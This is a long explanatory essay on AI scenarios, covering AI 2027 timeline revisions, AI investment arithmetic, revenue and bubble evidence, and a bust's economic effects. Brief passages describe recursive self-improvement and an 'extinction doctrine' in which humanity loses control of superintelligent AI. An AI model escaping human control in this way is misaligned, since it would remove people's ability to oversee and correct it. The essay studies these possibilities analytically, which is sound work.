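# Three scenarios for advanced AI: economic disappointment, concentrated control and an intelligence explosion

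## What a scenario argument claims and how to test one

Three scenarios often come up in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In one, AI earns less than its investors expect, and the disappointment damages the wider economy. In another, AI works well, and the few people and companies that own it gain lasting economic and political power. In a third, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes explosive. Each is the basis of a scenario argument, which claims that if one thing happened, another would follow. Someone can defend such a claim without saying how likely the first thing is.

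### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives an event a probability and usually a date, such as a 30% chance of a recession within two years. People can check what happened once the date has passed, but one outcome is little evidence of whether 30% was the right probability. Testing that takes many forecasts, to see whether the events a forecaster rated at 30% happened about three times in ten. A scenario describes one possible course of events without giving it a probability. A scenario argument adds the claim that a starting condition would cause a particular outcome. The argument is wrong if the condition holds and the outcome does not follow. If the condition never comes about, the argument remains untested.

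Planners use scenarios when they cannot agree on probabilities, and disagreement about advanced AI is severe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review cites surveys in which AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The median 2023 estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

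Defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without waiting for a consensus on its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach to AI. They suggest choosing futures that are plausible, serious and under-prepared for, and treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". They add that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance does not learn whether any policy would change that chance. A scenario laid out in steps at least has points where officials could intervene.

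The review largely assumes, however, that investment and technical progress will continue, and it deliberately does not work out what a long stagnation would look like. (The review discloses that language models drafted most of its text, under human direction and checking.) The literature on AGI dates therefore offers rather little evidence on the economic disappointment scenario, and that evidence has to come from economics and finance.

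### The four parts of each argument

It helps to write each argument in the same four parts. The starting condition is what has to be true first. The mechanism leads from that condition to an initial effect, the amplifier makes that effect large, and the outcome is the resulting state of the world.

The argument about economic disappointment starts with AI earning less than investors assumed when they set share prices and spending, however clever the technology is. Investors then mark down AI companies, and the companies cancel data centres. Many industries have had busts like this that hardly anyone outside them noticed. In this case, the size of the spending and the debt behind it amplify the bust by spreading the losses to lenders, suppliers and ordinary shareholders, and the outcome is a recession or a financial crisis.

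Unlike economic disappointment, the concentrated control scenario assumes that AI does much of the work people are now paid to do. Income shifts from workers to the owners of the models and of the computing power (compute) that trains and runs them. That alone would only change who is rich, but the owners' advantage becomes lasting if it compounds, with profits paying for more compute and better models, and wealth paying for political influence that protects their position. In the end, a few people or organisations decide how the most capable AI is used and receive most of the gains from it.

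The condition for an intelligence explosion is narrower, requiring only that AI systems become good at AI research. They then help build better systems, which are better still at the research, in a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The loop can also fade, with each round adding less than the one before. The amplifier is feedback strong enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of the research, a requirement economists can write as an equation. The outcome is AI progress much faster than before, by most definitions faster than exponential.

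The amplifier deserves the most suspicion in each argument. Without debt and contagion, an AI bust would mainly hurt people who bought AI shares, and only for a few years. Without compounding advantages, the leading AI companies would make good profits until competitors caught up. Without strong feedback, AI that helps with AI research would be one more useful research tool. A person could accept the starting condition of all three arguments and still expect these less dramatic outcomes.

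### Where the division comes from

The physicist Richard Jones described a similar set of scenarios in *The economic impact of AI*, a 2025 post on his blog Soft Machines. His first scenario is the intelligence explosion, in which AI both improves itself and speeds up the physical sciences, including the design of new kinds of computer chip. He calls this a relatively conservative version of the Silicon Valley consensus. He also points out that for anyone who believes it, putting every available resource into getting there first is both logical and in their own interest.

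In Jones's second scenario, "Excel in prose", language models automate verbal reasoning much as spreadsheets automated arithmetic and bookkeeping. He thinks most economists and policymakers outside the AI business hold something close to this view, and he cites a US National Academies report that treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits depend on new skills and new ways of organising work. In his third scenario, "crash and burn", AI turns out to be one of the biggest financial bubbles in history. He calls this view contrarian, but adds that contrarians are not always wrong. These attributions are his impressions, not survey findings, but they are a fair guide to who argues for what.

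Soft Machines does not treat concentrated control as a separate scenario. Jones presents it as a consequence of the intelligence explosion, in which whoever gets there first wins everything. This combines two distinct claims, because a handful of companies could come to dominate AI by ordinary means, without an explosion.

In July 2025 a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, published a study that did separate them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, placed five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development:

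- Plateau: AI hits technical limits and settles into useful, narrow applications.
- Big AI: a few companies deploy capable AI agents and consolidate their hold on the market.
- Diplomacy: a frightening incident pushes governments into governing AI together.
- Arms Race: AI automates AI research while the United States and China compete, with a thin American lead and no treaty.
- Takeoff: self-improving AI systems drive very rapid progress.

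*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, uses two axes. The first is the speed of progress. At the fast end, automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, while at the gradual end, progress levels off into more specialised systems. The second axis runs from one dominant developer to many competing ones. The Plateau, Big AI and Takeoff scenarios correspond fairly well to the three arguments above, while Diplomacy and Arms Race are about how governments respond.

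The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. The result was five scenarios with two endings each. The team considered giving them probabilities and decided against it. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. It denied that the benign futures were unlikely. The scenarios were chosen partly for their relevance to policy, so they should not be read as a sample of what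 is probable.

### Long chains and small probabilities

The main objection to scenarios is arithmetic. The probability of a whole chain is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on to the end. Suppose a story has six steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones are in place. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

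or about 26%. Every step is a good bet and the story as a whole is a bad one. Even at 90% a step it only reaches 53%. Detail makes a story feel more real while making it less likely, so a reader's intuition is apt to go wrong in exactly this place.

The arithmetic is correct but easy to misuse. Each step's probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. If 80% is instead each step's chance considered on its own, the chance of all six could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. In these scenarios, many of the steps tend to occur together. For instance, an AI system good enough to take over programming is also more likely to be good at designing experiments. Critics can also make a scenario seem less likely by dividing its steps. If an 80% step is split into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%, which leaves the product unchanged.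 Giving each part 80% lowers the estimate only because the list is longer. Finally, the 26% covers only one route to the outcome. If a second, independent route had the same probability, the chance of reaching the outcome by at least one of them would be a little over 45%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the best defence of detailed scenarios in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He concedes that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that working through a story in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when a particular one is unlikely. A critic who doubts that "AI will change everything" has no specific claim to dispute, but if the argument is set out in six numbered steps, she has to say which one she rejects, and both sides then know what evidence to look for.

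Disagreements that look total can sometimes be traced this way to a single step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of such a system and probably die out or lose its power for good. These two camps largely agree about the pace of AI development but disagree about whether the builders can keep control of what they have built. The replacement doctrine rejects an earlier step, because its adherents expect AI to automate a large share of human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. None of the three camps expects AI to disappoint, which may reflect how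 the paper selected its experts.

Identifying the disputed step does not show how likely it is, and a chain may leave out a step that neither side has thought of. It helps to tie each step to something observable. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about slow timelines once AI systems complete multi-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

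### *AI 2027* as a test case

The most prominent attempt to put this into practice is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company as its AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The authors said they aimed for predictive accuracy, invited readers to debate and counter the scenario, and planned prizes for the best alternatives. Because they offered it as something close to a forecast, people can grade it.

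The year in the title, which caused much confusion, was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. The median, the date by which someone gives even odds, falls after the mode when there is a long tail of late possibilities. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the authors' medians for AGI at publication between 2028 and 2035. Co-author Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and reported that the forecast had moved much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them with a dated history of the authors' views.

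There was a retreat, though a smaller one, and then a sharp reversal. The table gives median dates, except in the last row, which gives only a forecast that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

| Date of statement | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
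| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so they do not form one series. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

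The dates slipped at first because events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how one averages, but it is at least not flattering to them. The forecast was also specific enough for others to correct. Outside readers went through the code of the timelines model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

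The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that events were unfolding 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027* (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder was still very wide, running from June 2027 to October 2070.

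The largest change came in November, after METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of the author with the most aggressive forecast, and they concluded that the model had been wrong. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

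That revision relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate), and the authors said they had published in a hurry. It would be a mistake to treat 2027 as settled now, as it was to treat the scenario as refuted in January. Over two years, the forecast dates moved several years later and then most of the way back. The argument that automated coding leads to automated research and then to superintelligence did not change, and a critic who rejects either step has little reason to care about the dates.

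### Overlaps and the middle case

The three scenarios don't cover every possibility, and more than one could come true. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak made the same point in *Five Worlds of AI* about their own earlier list, which they modelled on five famous "worlds" in the theory of computation. Those worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, only one of which can be true. With AI, they wrote, humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds, in one that nobody described, or in several one after another. Two of their five, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", share the same technical assumptions. In both, AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but they differ in whether the gains spread or a tiny elite keeps them. Some people might call the same future "Futurama" and others "AI-Dystopia".

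Economic disappointment, concentrated control and an intelligence explosion can also overlap. The speed of AI progress and the concentration of control can vary separately, so a world can have both an intelligence explosion and concentrated control. A bust can also concentrate control further. In one ending of Özcan and colleagues' Plateau scenario, AI shares collapse and only the biggest companies are in a position to survive. A bust can happen even if the technology keeps improving. The Plateau scenario has AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic strongly suggests otherwise. This is evidence against the Plateau scenario, but it weakens the argument about economic disappointment much less, because that argument's condition concerns earnings. In Jones's crash, for example, rival models, many of them open source, destroy the pricing power of the companies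 that paid for the data centres.

A less dramatic scenario is that AI becomes steadily useful without causing an explosion or a collapse. "Excel in prose" describes this future most fully. Companies hand over meeting notes, summaries, routine letters and much of their programming to AI. The gains arrive late because each business first has to rearrange its work, but productivity growth recovers and may even double, returning to the rates of the 1990s. Biology and medicine benefit less than enthusiasts hoped because so little is understood about living things.

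The Centre for Future Generations concludes that non-disruptive scenarios, such as the middle case, are unlikely because even wide adoption of existing AI would change the nature of work. This conclusion is odd in a study that declined to assign likelihoods, and it partly depends on what "disruptive" means. Spreadsheets changed the nature of work for bookkeepers, but few people would call the result a crisis. In the middle case, Soft Machines expects many early AI companies to go bankrupt, while firms that build the technology into wider suites of business software make money. A string of AI bankruptcies would therefore fit the middle case about as well as a crash. Losses that spread to lenders and companies unrelated to AI would be better evidence of a crash.

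## Why AI could earn less than its investors expect

Investors have already priced in a great deal of success. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, roughly 25 times its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). A company valued that highly can grow very fast and still disappoint investors if it earns less than they assumed.

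AI could earn less than its investors expect for three separate reasons. The technology could stall, or stay too unreliable for customers to depend on. It could work, but businesses could take a decade or more to reorganise around it. Or it could work, spread and save its users a lot of money, while competition drove prices so low that its makers never recovered their costs. People often conflate these when they argue about an "AI bubble". An impressive new model is evidence against a stall, but it doesn't rule out a price war, which becomes more likely as more companies have very capable AI.

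### What the spending has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on computing equipment that is worthless after five years, and their investors want a return of 10% a year. The yearly payment that returns the money with interest comes from the same formula as a mortgage, where P is the price, r the required return and n the number of years:

payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) = $1,000 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $264 billion

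The companies need $264 billion a year left over after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of revenue, revenue has to reach $528 billion a year. After five years the equipment is worthless and they have to replace it.

This is an illustration with round numbers, and the answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Useful life | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed per year at a 50% margin |
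|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $576 billion | $1,152 billion |
| 3 years | $402 billion | $804 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $528 billion |
| 7 years | $205 billion | $411 billion |
| 10 years | $163 billion | $325 billion |

In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm warns that AI chips could become economically obsolete within two or three years. Goldman Sachs lists the chips' useful life first among the key assumptions behind its estimate of about $7.6 trillion in spending between 2026 and 2031. Even a chip that runs for five years may earn less each year as better ones arrive. If earnings fall by 30% a year, the chips have to bring in $447 billion in the first year to give the same return.

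Buildings lower the requirement because they last longer than computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power supply. If the buildings and power supply last 20 years, the requirement per trillion dollars invested drops to about $215 billion in cash, or $430 billion in revenue.

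Actual spending is now close to the trillion in the example. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. He cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which for the first time exceeds all the cash from their operations. At the mixed figure above, a year of spending at that level requires about $345 billion in additional annual revenue. If the companies spend that much every year, they will need about $1.7 trillion a year once five years' purchases are in service. This overstates the target somewhat, because the total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Companies also earn money from AI that they don't record as AI revenue, for instance when Meta uses it to target advertisements better.

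At their current pace, OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, together take in about $108 billion a year, under a third of what a single year of capital spending requires. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), put Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion. The total is rough because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The cloud companies' AI sales can't simply be added to it, because a good part of those sales is rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute out of the same $108 billion.

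Customers may never pay enough for AI to meet investors' expectations. The bond manager PIMCO considers a hypothetical case in which AI has 4.9 billion monthly users who each bring in $20 a month, or about $1.2 trillion a year in total. If the only benefit were saved labour, employers would have to cut workers' share of national income by four percentage points to justify that spending. New products and better services would reduce the cut needed.

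The best-known long-range figure is larger still. In the September draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American data centres planned or under way imply about $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. In his March draft, the figures were $8.2 trillion and 2.8%, already above the 2.4% he gives for American railway building between 1865 and 1890.

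The economist Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, notes that an October version of the estimate was lower again, at nearly $9 trillion and 3.2% of GDP. He mainly objects that the number describes what happens if developers complete a pipeline of projects, before accounting for the effects of prices, shortages and local politics. Greenstein considers half of it plausible, which would still be 1.6% of GDP, about what the March draft gives for the interstate highways and twice its figure for the telecoms boom around 2000. A smaller programme needs less revenue, so his correction makes underperformance less likely, provided that companies cancel projects before paying for the chips.

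### If the technology stalls

Storm argues that the strategy of improving models by making them bigger "must fail", and that the data centre bubble will then pop. In the crash scenario on Soft Machines, the early warning is that language models keep stating falsehoods with complete confidence, so nobody can rely on them for serious work.

The most direct evidence against a stall comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

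Customers don't need a success rate near 100% before they start paying for AI, so a score of 41% can be enough even though it means more failures than successes. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project and one AI attempt costs $120, including the time someone spends checking it (both figures are invented). A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails pays $705 on average at a 2.5% success rate, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. The client roughly breaks even at 21%, paying $594, and saves about a fifth of the budget at 41.3%, paying $472. The saving can disappear if bad results are hard to spot.

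Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a more discouraging result the same month. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* its staff took tasks from their own jobs, gave them to six recent models and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

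On the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch's standard, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. The index doesn't show a difference that an employer would notice in the first week, so revenue forecasts based on benchmark scores deserve suspicion. Still, both results suggest that AI is not yet as capable as a good employee but is improving quickly, and a stall currently looks like the least likely of the three routes.

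### If organisations adopt it slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI's economic effects will be delayed. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products companies build on those methods, and the changes people then make in how they work. Methods can improve in months, but working practices change only as fast as organisations can retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. In medicine and criminal justice, regulators slow these changes further, often with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users, because that counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who relies on it all day.

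*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held with invited experts in December 2025. It reports that the price of using some models had fallen by more than 99%, but that uncertain regulation, compliance costs, inertia and managers' distrust of the models still held up adoption. If price had been the main obstacle, a cut that large should have largely removed it.

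The figures sceptics usually cite come from a 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The blogger Turnbull, in *What happens if/when the AI bubble bursts*, quotes its main finding that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of spending. More than 80% of organisations had explored or piloted tools like ChatGPT, but the tools mostly helped individual workers and had no measurable effect on profit-and-loss accounts. The report covers pilot projects from more than a year ago, which used much weaker models than today's, and an effect can be real without showing up in company accounts. Businesses have kept buying AI since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's sales to businesses had doubled in a quarter and made up more than half of its revenue.

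In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how little all this might amount to. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and employers would find it profitable to automate some 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested labour savings of 27%, or about 14.4% of total costs once other inputs are included. The product is

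0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain in productivity of 0.66% over an entire decade.

The formula is sound as a first approximation, but Acemoglu's inputs make its result pessimistic. If employers automated every exposed task, the same formula would give 2.9%. Someone who expects AI agents to do half of all tasks at half the cost would get 25%. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of early chatbots and image recognition, and his figure for profitable automation assumed much higher costs than companies face today. His forecast for the decade is now badly out of date, though nobody has measured a gain large enough to refute it.

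The economic evidence so far is ambiguous. Jones noted in Soft Machines in 2025 that American productivity had turned up markedly since 2023. Part of the rise came from oil and gas and part from the technology industry itself, but service businesses that only use technology also improved, and Jones thought it at least plausible that AI had helped. The AI boom also distorts the statistics. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all American GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 to investment in AI infrastructure, which doesn't measure the returns on that investment. An article in the IMF (2026) magazine adds that GDP data count the data centres at once but miss the productivity gains elsewhere, as they did early in the computer age.

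### If competition passes the gains to users

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% of the questions right on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop.

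This is very good for users, but a company that sold only last year's level of ability, at market prices, would have to sell 13 times as much to keep its revenue constant. The leading companies avoid this by continually releasing something better, for which customers will pay more. But each release requires a great deal of research, and the resulting lead may last only months. If the lead disappears altogether, the companies also lose their pricing power, as in Jones's crash scenario.

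Falling prices hurt data centre owners more when they come from better hardware than from better software. Better software lets an old chip handle more queries, so its owner can cut prices and still earn as much, as long as demand keeps up. With better hardware, a competitor can charge a price that covers the cost of its new chips but is too low for owners of older chips ever to recover what they paid. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure combines the two effects, so it does not by itself show how fast existing equipment is losing value.

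Judging by history, users usually get most of the benefit of a new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations in the decades after 1948. That average covers many industries and may not hold for AI, where models cost so much that only a few companies can try to build them. But a technology could be worth trillions of dollars to society and return only a small fraction of that to its investors.

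OpenAI's accounts are the best available look at the problem, and they can support either side:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in three months, and its adjusted loss grew by 8%. Its costs, calculated by adding revenue and loss, rose 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If revenue and costs kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even after about four more quarters. However, the adjusted loss leaves out employees' share awards, which 金融界 put at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's verdict that the company "remains far off from profitability".

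The growth may not have lasted, either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and reportedly about the same at the end of November (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $50 billion figure had alarmed people in October because the company had told investors $70 billion a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Much of the alarm was misplaced, because the difference arose from the earlier figure counting sales through partners in full (Axios, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026).

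OpenAI's loss includes research on future models, so it does not prove that the company sells AI for less than it costs to run. OpenAI could presumably cut the loss by doing less research, but it would risk falling behind. The better evidence is how it won back customers, which The Straits Times attributes to "aggressive price cuts" and competitive new models. The newspaper adds that Anthropic's growth slowed over the same period. Competition is clearly having some effect, even though both companies are still growing exceptionally fast.

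### Testing for a bubble

Another approach is to set aside AI's economics and compare the present with past bubbles. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), published on London Business School's website in November 2026, reported a 97% probability that AI was in a financial bubble. Marco Grotteria, a finance professor at the school, carried out the study with economists there and at the University of Cambridge.

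According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, the researchers used a language model to identify about 468,000 articles with a substantive discussion of financial markets among some 796,000 from *The Economist*. The model scored each one on several signs of speculation, such as particular financial indicators and how excited the stories about prices were. The articles run from 1843 to 2013, and according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), the researchers examined 22 bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. They combined the scores in three statistical models and extended the resulting index to September 2026.

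The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. One model gives 97%, while the other two give about 40% from the same articles. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, identifies the high one as a dynamic factor model. Such a model treats many indicators as noisy readings of one hidden quantity that changes over time, here the degree of speculation. When the indicators all rise together, they count as confirming one another, and the model produces a very confident estimate. That confidence is justified if the indicators are separate pieces of evidence, but not if they all measure the same journalistic mood, in which case a model that weights the scores differently will give a less confident estimate.

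A high reading means that financial journalism sounds the way it did during episodes that historians later classed as bubbles. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that the reading is not the chance of a crash next month, though the heading on the business school's own page somewhat obscures this. The researchers also found that the press "cries wolf". According to Sputnik, coverage implied on average a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. Coverage was a useful signal when it was much more worried than usual, and crashes did follow whenever the index passed 40 to 50%. But 22 bubbles are far too few to tell a true 97% from a true 80%. Hindsight may also affect the scores, since a language model that scores an article from 1999 may well have learned what happened in 2000.

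Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, discusses a paper by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares that more than doubled within a year and then lost at least half their value over the next two years. He concludes that even an investor who has correctly spotted a bubble should not expect prices to fall soon. Evidence Investor reports that, according to the same paper, the press writes more about such shares as they rise and hardly ever warns about them, which is nearly the opposite of raising false alarms. Perhaps journalists worry about the market as a whole but praise individual companies.

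Simpler tests use prices alone. In *Valuing AI*, the investor Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as any price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, adjusted for inflation, and American shares have met that definition for a long time. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* finds that big American companies have been more expensive relative to ten years of earnings only in 1999 and 2000. It adds that high valuations predict poor returns fairly well over the long run but are useless over the short run. None of these tests can distinguish a technology that will stall from one that will succeed but make little money.

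### The optimists' case

The venture investor Tunguz calculates that AI revenue would have to grow by 55% a year for five years to get from roughly $150 billion today to $1.35 trillion. Optimists point out that Amazon's cloud business is growing at 37% a year, Microsoft's at 43% and Google's at 82%, and that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was more than two and a half times that of a year earlier. But growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and the global market for business software, which took decades to build, is only about $1.4 trillion.

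Optimists can also point to companies' spending on AI, since executives know their order books better than outsiders do. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' investment to infer how large an AI boom they expect. This is good evidence of what executives believe, but those beliefs can be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cable in 1999. A company that fears being left behind may also spend heavily on a bet it thinks is unlikely to be profitable.

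Expectations could also fall gradually. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, collects signs from October that investors had begun to distinguish strong AI companies from weak ones and to ask for evidence of returns. An economist at an Australian bank called this a "reassessment under way". If share prices and building plans adjust early enough, the gap between expected and actual earnings may close without a crash.

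The last argument is that the gains from a new technology can take years to arrive. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up less than a decade later. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors. *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026) reports similar arguments about AI from the IMF's October 2026 meetings. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, expects some bumps on the way to a lasting increase in what the economy can produce. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, thinks that people overestimate what a new technology will do at first and underestimate what it will do later.

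The historical lag is a good reply to those who think AI is useless, but it could hurt investors' returns. If the $1 trillion of five-year equipment earns nothing for two years while customers reorganise, it must bring in $487 billion in each of the remaining three years to give the same 10% return. That is 84% more than the $264 billion a year it needed without the delay. For an asset that lasts 30 years, such as a railway line, the same delay raises the annual requirement by only 23%, from $106 billion to $130 billion. Optimistic investors could therefore be right about productivity in the 2030s and still lose a good part of what they spent on chips in 2026.

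## How an AI investment bust would damage the wider economy

If AI companies' share prices halved, their data centres would still stand and their models would still run, but the wider economy would suffer. Technology companies would cancel orders for chips and buildings, shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, some borrowers would fail to repay their loans, and the countries that make the chips would lose their biggest customers.

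The world economy is now uncomfortably dependent on AI spending. According to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, the IMF expected growth of 3.1% in 2026 because strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from a war in the Middle East. Growth is also concentrated in fewer countries. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April.

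### Cancelled investment

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose AI investment goes from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, which adds about one percentage point to growth. If it stays at 3% the next year, it adds nothing, and growth is a point lower than in the first year. If it instead falls back to 2%, it subtracts a point, and growth is two points lower.

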